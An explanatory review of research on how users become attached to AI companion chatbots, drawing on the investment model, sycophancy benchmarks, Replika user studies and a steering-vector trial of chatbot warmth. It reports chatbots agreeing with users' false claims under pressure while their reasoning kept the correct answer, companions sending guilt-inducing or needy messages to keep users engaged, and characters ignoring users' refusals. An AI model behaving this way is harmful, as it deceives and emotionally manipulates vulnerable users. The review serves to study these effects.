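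Kelley and Riedl found that the effect of a user profile depends on the chatbot's role. They gave nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, invented user profiles with details such as age, education and personality. Another model compared each personalised reply with a generic one, so a score of 50% meant no difference. When the models gave personal advice, the personalised reply was more emotionally validating in 66% of pairs, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27%. In debates, where the model was closer to a peer, the personalised reply was more open to the user's opinion in 70% of pairs.

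So a profile made the model's advice gentler in tone but more willing to challenge the user, while in a debate it made the model more accommodating. A companion seems closer to a peer than to an adviser, which suggests a profile would make it more accommodating, but nobody in these tests was discussing a relationship with the chatbot. The researchers also gave one model neutral text instead of a profile, and this had no effect. That appears to conflict with the filler result from Jain and colleagues, but length may explain the difference, since their filler matched the length of student conversations that averaged about 34,000 tokens.

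*PersistBench* reports the highest figures. The median model gave sycophantic answers in 97.8% of tests with stored beliefs, and even the best, GPT-5.2, did so in 59%. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a failure if even one of three replies was bad. They also tested a strict filter that let through only memories closely resembling the question. It reduced sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but the models then failed to make full use of helpful memories 97% of the time, up from 20%. With that method at least, reducing the flattery also removed most of what made the chatbot seem to know the user.

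### How long conversations change agreement

Users who want agreement are also more likely to get it if they persist. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user who made a new argument at each turn, for up to 25 turns. They recorded when the chatbot first asserted the user's false claim as true. On 100 questions with a false assumption, GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 25% of cases within five turns and 65% within 25, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 51% and 97%. When the user's claim was a stereotype about a group of people, the 25-turn rates were lower, at 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

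These totals could only rise, because each conversation ended at the first collapse, so they do not by themselves show that a model becomes easier to sway as a conversation goes on. GPT-5.6 Terra had not collapsed on 75 questions after five turns, and it collapsed on 20 of those (27%) in the next five. It collapsed on 7 of the 42 questions that remained after turn 20 (17%) in the last five turns. For this model, the long conversation seems to have worked much as regenerating does, by giving the user more chances. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks different, because it collapsed on 42 of its remaining 49 questions between turns 6 and 10, a higher rate than in the first five turns.

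The *FIGS* conversations were shorter and more natural, with five replies each. Pulipaka and colleagues report that sycophancy built up over the turns, because 94% of the failures came after the first reply. If failures had been spread evenly across the five replies, 80% would have come after the first, so the build-up is real but much smaller than a reader might infer from the 94%.

In the 25-turn tests, the chatbot softened its position in 44.3% of the turns where the simulated user made an emotional appeal, a higher rate than for any other tactic. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so other features of those turns may have contributed. Still, people in a relationship with a chatbot often make such appeals. Tang and colleagues also examined models whose written reasoning they could read, and the reasoning still contained the correct answer in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed.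 A user who finally gets an AI partner to agree may therefore feel that they have persuaded it when their argument has changed only its reply.

### The slower route through training

Conversations can also change the chatbot's weights, but the change comes later and affects every user. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, a company collects judgements about which of two replies people prefer. It trains a second model to predict these preferences, then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly. The company does this in large batches between releases.

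Xie and Wang point out that companion users produce preference data in the course of the relationship. Someone who rejects one reply and keeps another supplies a preferred and a rejected version of the same message. Users can also judge replies with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Citing earlier research on Replika, Xie and Wang report that the terms of service of Character.AI and Replika allow the companies to use what users create "for any purpose" and to train and improve their models. They add that users can delete an avatar but cannot separately withdraw the traces of how they shaped it.

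Terms like these establish what a company may do, but Xie and Wang have no data on how much any company trains on intimate chats. Regenerating a reply is also an ambiguous signal, because people sometimes do it out of curiosity or to get a shorter answer. One person's choices would have very little effect on a model trained on those of millions, so this training cannot explain why a particular companion comes to suit its user.

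If people reliably keep the affectionate reply and a company trains on those choices, the AI could still become more affectionate for every user. In the example above, 40% of the next version's replies might suit an affectionate user, instead of 30%, before that user had done any work. People who never wanted affection would get more of it too. Researchers often trace sycophancy to training of this kind, because people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. Sycophancy is difficult to remove afterwards. Pulipaka and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which even carefully filtered training data produced sycophantic models.

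### What users cannot control

Skjuve and colleagues warn that customisation can create "pseudo-autonomy", an illusion of control over a system whose limits a company sets. One of these limits is the amount of text a model can take in. Some recent models accept more than a million tokens, but the chat history of the woman in Pang's study was far longer, at more than five million words. When a conversation exceeds the limit, the software has to shorten it. Tang and colleagues, for example, gave their smallest models only the ten most recent turns. The text it cuts no longer affects the reply, unless a memory or the persona prompt preserves it.

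Some models fail well before the official limit. Llama 4 Scout produced gibberish in response to 38% of the student conversations that Jain and colleagues gave it. For example, it answered a request for advice with "You are Llama 4". The researchers left all the conversations that produced gibberish out of the model's results.

Filters also limit what a user's effort can achieve. Skjuve and colleagues describe earlier research in which people who used ChatGPT for mental health support wanted to talk without its restrictions on some topics. If a filter blocks every reply of the kind a user wants, regenerating will never produce one.

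Users usually cannot see the company's own instructions either. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults chat for a month with Day, a companion whose system prompt contained goals they did not know about. Some felt pushed when Day kept asking about their feelings, and took its sudden changes of subject as an attempt to take over the conversation. When the researchers later revealed the instructions, some participants felt more in control, while others were disenchanted to learn of the "puppet strings". Users rarely see such instructions in everyday use, so they may think that something a developer wrote came from the character or from their own work on it.

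Finally, a company can replace the model. The user may still have the persona, the memories and the chat history, but a model with new weights can respond differently to the same text. For example, the students' memory profiles made Gemini 2.5 Pro far more agreeable but had no significant effect on GPT 5.1. A user who moves a partner to another service takes the same risk and may have to repeat much of the correcting.

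## How effort turns into attachment

Months of correcting and confiding give a person something to lose by leaving, even when the latest replies disappoint. The social psychologist Caryl Rusbult built such losses into a theory of why people stay together, called the investment model. Rusbult (1980), in *Commitment and Satisfaction in Romantic Associations*, expressed it as an equation, which in simplified form reads:

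commitment = satisfaction + investment − quality of alternatives

Commitment is the intention to stay in a relationship and a feeling of attachment to it. Satisfaction is how much the relationship pleases a person compared with what they expect of relationships in general. The quality of alternatives is how good the best other option is, whether that is another partner, time with friends or being alone. Investment is what a person would lose by leaving. Some of it goes straight into the relationship, such as time, emotional effort and private disclosures. Other investments, such as mutual friends and shared memories, become tied to the relationship.

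### Staying while enjoying it less

Suppose a user scores satisfaction, investment and alternatives from 0 to 10, and all three count equally. In the first month satisfaction is 7, investment is 2 and alternatives are 5, so commitment is 7 + 2 − 5 = 4. Half a year later the replies have become repetitive, and satisfaction has dropped to 4. But the user has also written a long persona and confided a great deal, raising investment to 6, and has let some friendships lapse, lowering alternatives to 3. Commitment has therefore risen to 4 + 6 − 3 = 7, even though the user is less satisfied.

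Weighting satisfaction, investment and alternatives equally exaggerates the rise in commitment. *The Investment Model of Commitment Processes* (Rusbult, Agnew and Arriaga, 2011) cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies with more than 11,000 participants, which gave satisfaction a weight of 0.51, investment 0.24 and alternatives −0.22. With these weights, and assuming that a point means the same on every scale, commitment in the example falls by about 0.1 instead of rising by 3. The extra investment and the lost friendships would still almost cancel out a large drop in satisfaction. A later meta-analysis of 202 samples and 50,427 people, *Commitment in relationships* (Tran, Judge and Kashima, 2019), also found that commitment correlates most strongly with satisfaction (0.65), followed by investment (0.53) and the quality of alternatives (−0.43).

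Correlations like these mostly compare different people, whereas a loop involves change within one person. For *A Longitudinal Test of the Investment Model*, Rusbult (1983) sent 34 students in new relationships a questionnaire every 17 days for seven months. Students whose investment grew faster also became committed faster. Trends in investment (with a weight of 0.40) and alternatives (−0.46) predicted the trend in commitment better than the trend in satisfaction did (0.24). With weights like these, commitment in the example would rise by nearly two points. Students whose partners eventually left them had kept investing as heavily as those who stayed together. Rusbult called this entrapment, but only four students were in this group, far too few to establish a pattern.

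To test cause and effect, Rusbult had earlier asked 171 students to imagine being a character who must decide whether to start dating someone new. The character had been with the current partner for a month in some versions of the story and for a year in others. In a third set, the character had been with the partner for a year and would also have to give up a job to date the new person. On a scale from 3 to 27, average commitment was 16.6 after a month, 17.5 after a year and 18.6 after a year with the job at stake. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three sets.

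So investment made people hold on to the imagined relationship without making it more pleasant. These differences were small, but Rusbult and Martz found a similar pattern among women at a domestic violence shelter, in a study that Rusbult and colleagues describe. Whether a woman returned to her partner was strongly related to her investment and poor alternatives, but had little or no relation to her satisfaction. The investment model therefore better explains why people stay than why they feel affection, much as people can want an experience without liking it.

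The equation does not require a partner who cares in return, and researchers have used it to predict people's commitment to jobs, banks and brands. It fits AI companions poorly in one respect, because Rusbult counts something as an investment only if a person cannot take it elsewhere. Months of chat history are hard to move, but a user can copy a persona prompt in seconds, so the prompt ties the user to the character more than to the app.

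Plans may also count as investments, since leaving means giving them up. Rusbult and colleagues cite a study in which couples' future plans predicted commitment beyond what the partners had already put in. This could help explain strong commitment in someone who has known an AI partner for only a few weeks but has already imagined their wedding.

### Effects that may come only once

A sunk cost is one that a person cannot recover whether they carry on or stop, such as last year's subscription to a companion app. A shared history with the companion is different, because the user can still enjoy it and would lose it by leaving. Only the history is a good reason to stay, but people act on sunk costs too. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) compared theatregoers who had paid different prices for a season ticket. Those who had paid more went to more plays over the next six months,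 which the researchers attributed to a wish not to appear wasteful.

The effect of a single payment seems to wear off. In a 1998 study, John Gourville and Dilip Soman found that gym members went most often just after paying, then less often until the next bill. Regular payments could renew the effect, as could further work on a companion. But a sunk cost mainly gives people a reason to return, and doesn't necessarily make them fonder of what they return to.

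In effort justification, people come to like something more because they put effort into getting it. In 1959 Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills invited female students to join a discussion group about sex. Some first had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter, while others read milder words or nothing. They all then heard the same recording of a deliberately dull discussion of animal behaviour. The women who had read the obscene material rated the discussion and its members more highly than the others did. Aronson and Mills argued that people find it uncomfortable to have suffered for something worthless, and ease the discomfort by deciding that it was worth having.

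A user who has spent a weekend struggling with a persona prompt may judge the result generously for the same reason. The effect should be strongest when the replies are mediocre, since good replies would justify the effort on their own. But Aronson and Mills measured liking only once, straight after the effort, so their experiment does not show that liking keeps growing.

People also overvalue things they have made themselves. Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely named this the IKEA effect in 2012. In one experiment, people who had assembled a plain storage box bid an average of 78 cents for it, while people who received the same box ready-made bid 48 cents. In another, beginners who folded origami valued their own work almost as highly as other people valued an expert's, though those other people thought the beginners' work nearly worthless. The effect depended on finishing the job.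 People bid much less when the researchers stopped them before the last steps, and the extra value disappeared when people took apart what they had built.

More work does not necessarily produce a larger effect. *Can IKEA effect promote empathy for agents?* (Tsumura and Yamada, 2023), which found that building a robot increased people's empathy for it, also describes a study of children by Marsh and colleagues. The IKEA effect appeared at age five, and among five- and six-year-olds it did not depend on how much effort the child had made. If adults are similar, finishing a persona gives one boost and another hundred hours of work adds little. But a companion is never quite finished, so each successful correction might feel like a small completed job and give the user another boost. The box and origami experiments cannot settle this, because participants made something once and then priced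 it.

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", whoever legally owns it. Jon Pierce, Tatiana Kostova and Kurt Dirks argued in 2001 that people develop this feeling by controlling a thing, getting to know it intimately and putting something of themselves into it. Designing a companion involves all three. The feeling can arise quickly. In 2009 Joann Peck and Suzanne Shu found that just touching an object, such as a mug, increased people's sense of owning it. Intimate knowledge takes longer to build, so the feeling might also deepen over months.

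However, ownership does not explain the attachment of the devoted users who emptied their prompts. Someone who wants the AI to be a free partner is trying to give up control, which is one of the main sources of ownership.

In the simple model of the loop, a one-time boost in effort fades. With a gain of 0.8, one extra hour of effort this week leads to 0.8 extra hours next week, 0.64 the week after, and so on. The extra effort adds up to five hours, including the first, and effort then returns to its earlier level. Effort rises permanently only if the boost lasts or keeps recurring.

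### Effects that can build on themselves

In 1973 Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor proposed social penetration theory, which holds that people grow closer by sharing increasingly private things. Arthur Aron and colleagues tested a compressed version of this process in 1997 by giving pairs of strangers 45 minutes of questions to discuss. Pairs whose questions became steadily more personal felt closer afterwards than pairs who made small talk.

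A 1994 meta-analysis by Nancy Collins and Lynn Carol Miller found that people disclose more to those they like, and also come to like people because they have disclosed to them. Together, these effects form a self-reinforcing loop, even if the listener doesn't improve. The loop probably slows as a person runs out of secrets, but they still have new events to talk about each day. Between people, some of the closeness also comes from hearing the other person's secrets, which a chatbot can only make up.

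Commitment can also reinforce itself. Wieselquist, Rusbult and colleagues (1999) studied this in two groups of human couples over time and called the process mutual cyclical growth. When one partner puts the relationship first, the other sees this as a sign of caring, trusts more, becomes more committed and starts to put the relationship first too.

A chatbot may contribute only affectionate text to this exchange, but that could be enough if the user takes it as a sign of caring. Part of the process doesn't depend on what the partner does. Acting for the sake of a relationship reminds people that they care about it, and Rusbult and colleagues suggest that people later see their past sacrifices as investments. For example, a woman who spends an evening reassuring her AI partner may feel more committed the next day because of what she did, whatever the chatbot replied.

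Users also become attached by caring for an AI that seems to need it. Attachment theory distinguishes the urge to seek comfort from the urge to provide it, and De Freitas argues that AI companions bring out both. A chatbot can send messages expressing loneliness or fear, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" A user who leaves then loses a source of comfort and also feels they are abandoning someone in need.

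People help those they like, but helping someone can also increase the helper's affection for them. In a 1969 experiment by Jon Jecker and David Landy, students won some money, and the experimenter asked some of them to return it as a personal favour. These students later liked him more than the students who kept their winnings did. The experiment involved a single favour, but an AI companion with an insecure character can seem to need help every day. Caring about a companion may also lead people to put in more effort when the product gets worse. If a chatbot seems lost or unhappy, a user who feels responsible for it may give it more attention, while a user who only wanted entertainment would go elsewhere.

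De Freitas offers two predictions that experiments could test. If researchers make people more attached to a companion, for example by personalising it, messages about the AI's distress should keep them in the conversation longer. If people see less of others because they are caring for the AI instead, guilt and a sense of responsibility should help explain this, even after researchers account for how much comfort the AI gives them. He suspects that older people who have lost relatives or pets are especially susceptible, because they have fewer others to look after.

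In the cycle that Pang and colleagues describe, effort deepens feelings by improving the replies. But confiding, caring and justifying one's effort can also deepen feelings directly, so a person could grow more attached to a chatbot that did not adapt to them at all. In the earlier example with invented numbers, each hour of effort produced one unit of feeling through better replies, and each unit of feeling led to 0.8 hours of further effort. If each hour also produces 0.1 units of feeling directly, the gain rises from 0.8 to 0.88, and weekly effort settles at 8.3 hours instead of 5. Removing a chatbot's memory would therefore weaken such a loop but might not stop it.

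### What people with AI partners report

In 2025, Ray Djufril, Jessica Frampton and Silvia Knobloch-Westerwick applied the investment model to romances with Replika. They recruited 29 people, aged 16 to 72 and mostly men, from online Replika communities, according to Petrova (2025) in *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children with AI*. All of the participants considered their chatbot a romantic partner and answered open questions about the relationship in writing.

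Their answers touch on every term in Rusbult's equation. Participants were satisfied because the chatbot made them feel wanted and did not judge them. Their alternatives often seemed poor. Some had a distant partner, and others compared the chatbot favourably with their exes. One woman said that any future human partner should have a character like her Replika's, which could make the alternatives look even worse. Participants had invested in the relationship by telling the chatbot about past trauma and suicidal thoughts, and had "trained" it through repeated conversation. Some role-played marriages and pregnancies, which the researchers interpreted through the investment model, as The Debrief's *She was and is pregnant with my babies* also reports. One woman had edited photographs to show herself and her AI partner together.

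Replika's developers strained these relationships in February 2023, when they removed erotic roleplay and the chatbots began turning down intimate messages. Nearly all the participants were very upset, and a 62-year-old man compared the change to a lover suggesting that they just be friends. According to the investment model, people who have invested heavily tend to stay through such a drop in satisfaction, and many participants did. They blamed the developers and saw the chatbot as a fellow victim. One participant tried to support the Replika in return for its past help.

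Both the investment model and the caring explanation would predict this. But the study, like Pang's, left out users who had given up on their chatbot. Participants also recalled the episode after the developers had restored the feature, when staying loyal may have seemed wiser than it did at the time. The study did not measure investment or commitment, so it cannot show that people who had invested more were more likely to stay.

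*Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* provides such scores, though not for commitment in Rusbult's sense. After interviewing 52 users, the researchers turned what they had heard into a questionnaire and gave it to 673 users in China, who were 23 years old on average. They concentrated on the 474 who saw the AI as a confidant, friend, romantic partner or family member. Then they used factor analysis, a method that finds groups of statements which people tend to answer alike. They identified four groups in half of this sample and confirmed them in the other half:

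- emotional realism: believing that the AI's care and the connection with it are genuine;
- separation anxiety: distress at losing the AI or not being recognised by it;
- emotional investment: confiding in the AI and comforting it;
- romantic intimacy: romantic or sexual interaction with the AI, and fantasies about it.

The emotional investment scale has five statements. Two are about calming or comforting the AI when it seems upset, and the others are about sharing distress, daily life and achievements with it. After the interviews, the researchers had placed comforting the AI under a separate theme, emotional projection. In the survey, however, people who comforted the AI also tended to confide in it, although the comforting statements fit the scale less closely, with loadings of 0.43 and 0.48, compared with 0.74 for confiding when distressed. De Freitas recommends measuring the urge to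 seek comfort separately from the urge to give it, but this scale combines them.

The emotional investment dimension is much narrower than user investment, since none of its statements mentions writing prompts, correcting replies or spending money. It also differs from time spent, as it correlated at only 0.21 with daily hours of use, compared with 0.62 with emotional realism and 0.58 with separation anxiety.

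The four dimensions overlap considerably. When the researchers added a general factor for the strength of the bond, one of the four no longer emerged reliably. So the survey supports treating emotional investment as a distinguishable part of the bond, but perhaps not as one that varies independently of the rest.

The researchers surveyed people only once, so the correlation of 0.62 does not show whether effort makes the relationship feel real or the other way around. Loneliness could also increase both. The researchers suggest that people put in effort because the bond feels authentic, and that the effort then strengthens the bond.

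The questionnaire's wording may also have inflated the correlations. The researchers removed every statement where agreeing would indicate a weaker bond, because answers to these statements had grouped together by wording. As a result, someone who tends to agree with any statement would score highly on all four dimensions.

The scale is also hard to use for testing the loop because its total score includes the five statements that measure emotional investment. Investment has a correlation of 0.83 with the total, but some of that correlation is automatic because of this overlap. To find out whether investment leads to attachment, a researcher would have to measure attachment without these statements and record people's investment before their attachment changed.

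## What the system's features contribute

Users get more from an hour of effort with some chatbots than with others. In the simple model of the loop, different features act on different links. When contact is easy, a given amount of feeling leads to more effort because little stops the user from acting on it. Replies that fit the user make each hour more rewarding, and memory preserves what the user has put in and carries the benefit into the next conversation. If the chatbot seems to have feelings, the same reply is more moving, and the user may also feel responsible for the AI.

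### Easy contact

Companions are always available and cost little or nothing, as *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes. Confiding in them also carries little social risk, since a chatbot doesn't get tired of listening or tell anyone else.

Both kinds of saving appear in teenagers' accounts. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities, used keywords and a language model to find those probably written by someone aged 13 to 17, and grouped quotations from 3,930 of them into 53 topics. One poster liked getting support without waiting for permission or an appointment. Another could say things to a chatbot because no real person was there to judge them. A third practised romantic conversations with an AI and then found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt.

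Easy contact with a chatbot can also make other people seem worse by comparison. One poster wrote that the chatbot supplied most of what they wanted, and that real people now had a harder time meeting their expectations. In Rusbult's terms, this lowers the quality of the alternatives, so commitment could rise even if the chatbot got no better. Another poster had a panic attack after waking up to find the site down.

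These posts show what can happen but not how often. The researchers told the language model to look for dependence and distress, and they inferred the posters' ages from clues such as mentions of school. None of the trials described below varied availability, so the evidence that it matters comes mostly from what users say.

### Answering, remembering and seeming to be someone

Namvarpour and colleagues identify three other affordances that can make a chatbot feel like a partner:

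- contingent communication: the chatbot answers what this user has just said, at the moment they say it;
- relational continuity: the user feels that past conversations remain part of one relationship;
- perceived subjectivity: the chatbot seems to be someone, with a personality, preferences or concerns.

Together, these features produce perceived reciprocity, the researchers' term for the impression that the relationship goes both ways. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, produced only part of this impression because it could answer users but did not build a shared history with them.

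Continuity depends on a companion's personality and writing style as well as its memory for facts. One poster wanted a familiar character back, with its usual wording, emojis and excited punctuation. Another felt a character had died when a model update changed its personality. Some users copied old conversations into new accounts, but one thought a character rebuilt on another service would not feel like the same companion. A persona prompt may be easy to move, as the discussion of Rusbult's model noted, but moving it does not preserve everything the user recognises.

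People can feel obligated to a chatbot that seems to have its own thoughts and feelings, even when they know it is artificial. One teenager felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot. Another described a character that acted upset when told that the teenager would be away.

Users sometimes put in effort because a feature fails. One poster kept reminding a character of things it had forgotten. Another set up a character as a parent, but the chatbot kept turning the relationship sexual. Others edited replies in which characters ignored a refusal. This effort could still add to what a person has invested, even though it doesn't come from growing affection. A count of corrections would therefore include both those made out of devotion and those made to fix a defect.

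The three-part account is an interpretation of posts, and the researchers do not claim that reciprocity alone causes attachment. The account is useful because its parts can occur separately. Experimenters can, for example, compare a chatbot that remembers everything but has no personality with one that seems warm but forgets each conversation.

### A trial that varied warmth

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative experiment on these features. The researchers, mostly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to adjust a model's warmth in small steps.

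As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the replies in a chosen direction. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of pairs of replies, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. Adding the vector made the first kind more likely, and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. A multiplier, λ, sets the dose:

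steered activations = ordinary activations + λ × steering vector

The trial used five levels of warmth, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. The warmer versions had more personality and humour, simulated emotions, claimed to have personal experiences, disclosed more about themselves and showed more interest in the user.

A prompt could also make a model warmer, but users can override a prompt during a conversation. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through, prompted models shifted by about four points on a ten-point warmth scale, while a strongly steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. Steering made the treatment reliable, but it also meant that participants could do little to reshape the AI's character. The trial therefore measures the effect of warmth when participants are largely unable to do one of the main kinds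 of relational labour.

The 2,028 participants were UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the final session. They talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised the conversation topic and whether the AI had memory of earlier sessions. About half the participants discussed their health, careers, relationships and other personal matters, while the rest debated UK policy. The AI received summaries of earlier conversations for about half the participants and started each session without them for the others.

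The table gives the average effects of warmth and topic in points out of 100. "Warm" covers the two positive doses and "cold" the two negative ones.

| Measure | Warm AI compared with cold | Personal topics compared with politics |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | no significant difference |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| How helpful it was | no significant difference | −4.3 |
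| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |

Warmth mostly changed what the AI seemed to be, while personal topics did more to make people rely on it. The gap in reliance between personal and policy discussions grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Part of this is unsurprising, since people who discuss their own problems have more occasion to use the advice than people who debate policy.

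Warmth also raised separation distress by 6 points. The researchers measured this weekly by asking how far people agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Average answers were below the midpoint of the scale. Distress rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with warmer ones, but most of the rise came in the final week. By then, participants knew they were about to lose the AI, so some of the apparent growth in attachment may be a reaction to the trial ending.

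Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of warmth (λ = 0.5) and fell at the highest dose. Kirk and colleagues suggest that excessive emotion and claims of human experience put people off. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model was about as warm as a dose of 0.28. If the same curve applies to other models, a company could have increased attachment by making a typical 2025 assistant a little warmer.

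At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the AI. Doing so took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% said goodbye. Their separation distress averaged 66, compared with 36 among those who left without a goodbye. In a parallel study, 1,506 other people had a single conversation with the AI, and the odds of a goodbye were half as high. Goodbyes were also most common at moderate warmth, but the coldest version drew many as well, so warm and cold versions did not differ on average. The test is therefore stronger evidence that people grow attached to a chatbot they talk to every day than it is evidence that warmth causes the attachment.

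### Wanting and liking

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking an experience (getting pleasure from it) and wanting it (feeling driven to return to it). The two usually go together, but a smoker, for example, may crave cigarettes more each year while enjoying them less.

Kirk and colleagues found signs of such a separation. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth this lead had shrunk to 4. The warm versions lost about 0.17 points per session while the cold ones gained 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from rising ratings for the cold versions. Feelings of being understood also declined over the month, fastest with the warmer versions, yet separation distress increased. A company that chose between models after one conversation would see the 11-point lead but not these later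 changes.

The researchers then estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. They measured liking with ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was, and wanting with separation distress.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23.0% who came to want the AI more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency formation, which is a strong description for a simple classification. Any rise in wanting and any fall in liking counted, however small, and the study measured wanting with one question asked four times. Wanting rose in about 68% of people and liking fell in about 41%. If the two trends were unrelated, about 28% of people (68% of 41%) would fall in the dependency group. The actual share is lower, so wanting and liking tended to move together,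 and the 23% alone does not show that something made them diverge.

The comparison between warm and cold versions is better evidence because the researchers assigned people to them at random. They expressed the difference as a number needed to harm, which is how many people must receive a treatment for one more of them to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with the warm AI − risk with the cold AI)

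For warm versions, the number needed to harm was 23, which means the risk was about 4 percentage points higher than with cold versions. With an overall rate of 23%, this corresponds to roughly 25% of people with a warm AI and 21% with a cold one. Most people who showed the pattern with a warm AI would therefore probably have shown it with a cold one too. For people who had both a warm AI and personal conversations, compared with those who had neither, the number needed to harm fell to 11, a difference of about 9 points. "Harm" here means only that participants fit the pattern, since nobody diagnosed them with a dependency.

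In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the AI Security Institute's research, the institute's Anna Gausen presents the trial as having found self-reinforcing loops of attachment and separation distress. The paper makes the weaker claim that people with more separation distress also intended to seek more AI companionship in future, and calls this associative evidence consistent with a cycle. The schedule fixed how often participants talked to the AI, so they could not respond to stronger feelings by talking to it more often. The trial therefore supports the link from features to feelings, but leaves largely untested whether stronger feelings lead people to put in more effort.

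### Wellbeing after a month

Before and after the four weeks, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The effects of the warm and cold versions on emotional health differed by no more than about a twentieth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ from the average). Social health did not differ significantly between the two versions, and memory made no difference to either score.

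People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm AI than after talking to a cold one, by 2.5 points out of 100. This benefit shrank over the month.

People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. To check whether the personal conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had talked to the AI only once. The personal group's emotional health was about the same as theirs, and the political group's was slightly better. This suggests that the personal group missed a benefit rather than suffered harm. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

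A null result from this trial does not settle whether companions help or harm their committed users. The researchers recruited from the general population and paid participants £12 an hour, which gave those who might have quit a reason to continue. Participants who wanted to use the chatbot for longer could not, whereas people in the separate trial by MIT and OpenAI could. Five to ten minutes a day is also far less than many of Pang's participants spent. And because everyone in the main trial talked to some version of the AI, the randomised comparison is between kinds of chatbot and does not show what would have happened without one.

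The trial took place in 2025 and used Llama-3.1-70B, which was already well behind the best systems. The steering vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. Sycophancy rose from 37% to 89% on the researchers' tests, across a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used. Some of what participants felt as warmth may therefore have been agreement, and a companion that was affectionate but willing to disagree might have affected them differently.

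### Why memory did so little

Participants in the Kirk trial noticed the memory. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, those with the memory gave an average score of 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for those without it. But memory had no significant effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the AI. It moved their view of the AI about 3 points from tool towards friend, a fifth of the effect of warmth. It also made AI seem 4.5 points more conscious.

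Warm replies may have partly substituted for memory by giving people the impression of a shared past with the AI. Among people whose AI had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13 points higher for remembering them than those with a cold version did.

A second trial, Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. In it, 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another's received summaries of earlier sessions, and a third's received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire. Changes in how close people felt to the AI, and in how competent and useful they found it, came mainly from talking to it repeatedly rather than from personalisation. Personalisation did change some attitudes and behaviour around seeking advice and sharing information.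 The researchers had aimed for about 1,140 participants to reliably detect fairly small effects, so they may have missed very small ones.

Memory could even reduce the work that users do, because they have less to explain to a chatbot that remembers earlier sessions. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) followed people who used PAIR, a companion with this kind of memory, for 14 days. They opened it about as often at the end as at the start, but their opening accounts of what had happened got about 3.4% shorter each day, and their messages 4.3% shorter. Compounded from the first day to the last, these are drops of about 36% and 43%. Ratings of PAIR's helpfulness rose slightly over the same period. The researchers link the change to users' growing familiarity with how PAIR responds. The cause is uncertain because nobody in this comparison used a version without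 memory, but the pattern doesn't fit a simple loop in which better replies always lead users to put in more effort.

These results seem to conflict with the grief that users describe when a companion forgets them. One possible explanation is that memory matters more once it holds something worth keeping. A lapse after five days of assigned advice sessions loses a few facts, while a lapse after a year of confiding may erase much of what the user has put into the relationship. Neither trial lasted long enough to test this, and neither took away a memory that people had come to rely on.

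### Companions that ask for care

Features can also draw out effort directly. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, by Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker of the University of Washington, is based on interviews with 16 people who had dated an AI when they were about 18 to 25, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. The companions ended many replies with a question, which gave the user a reason to write again. Some also expressed needs. When one man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got busier or better. He immediately asked what was worrying it.

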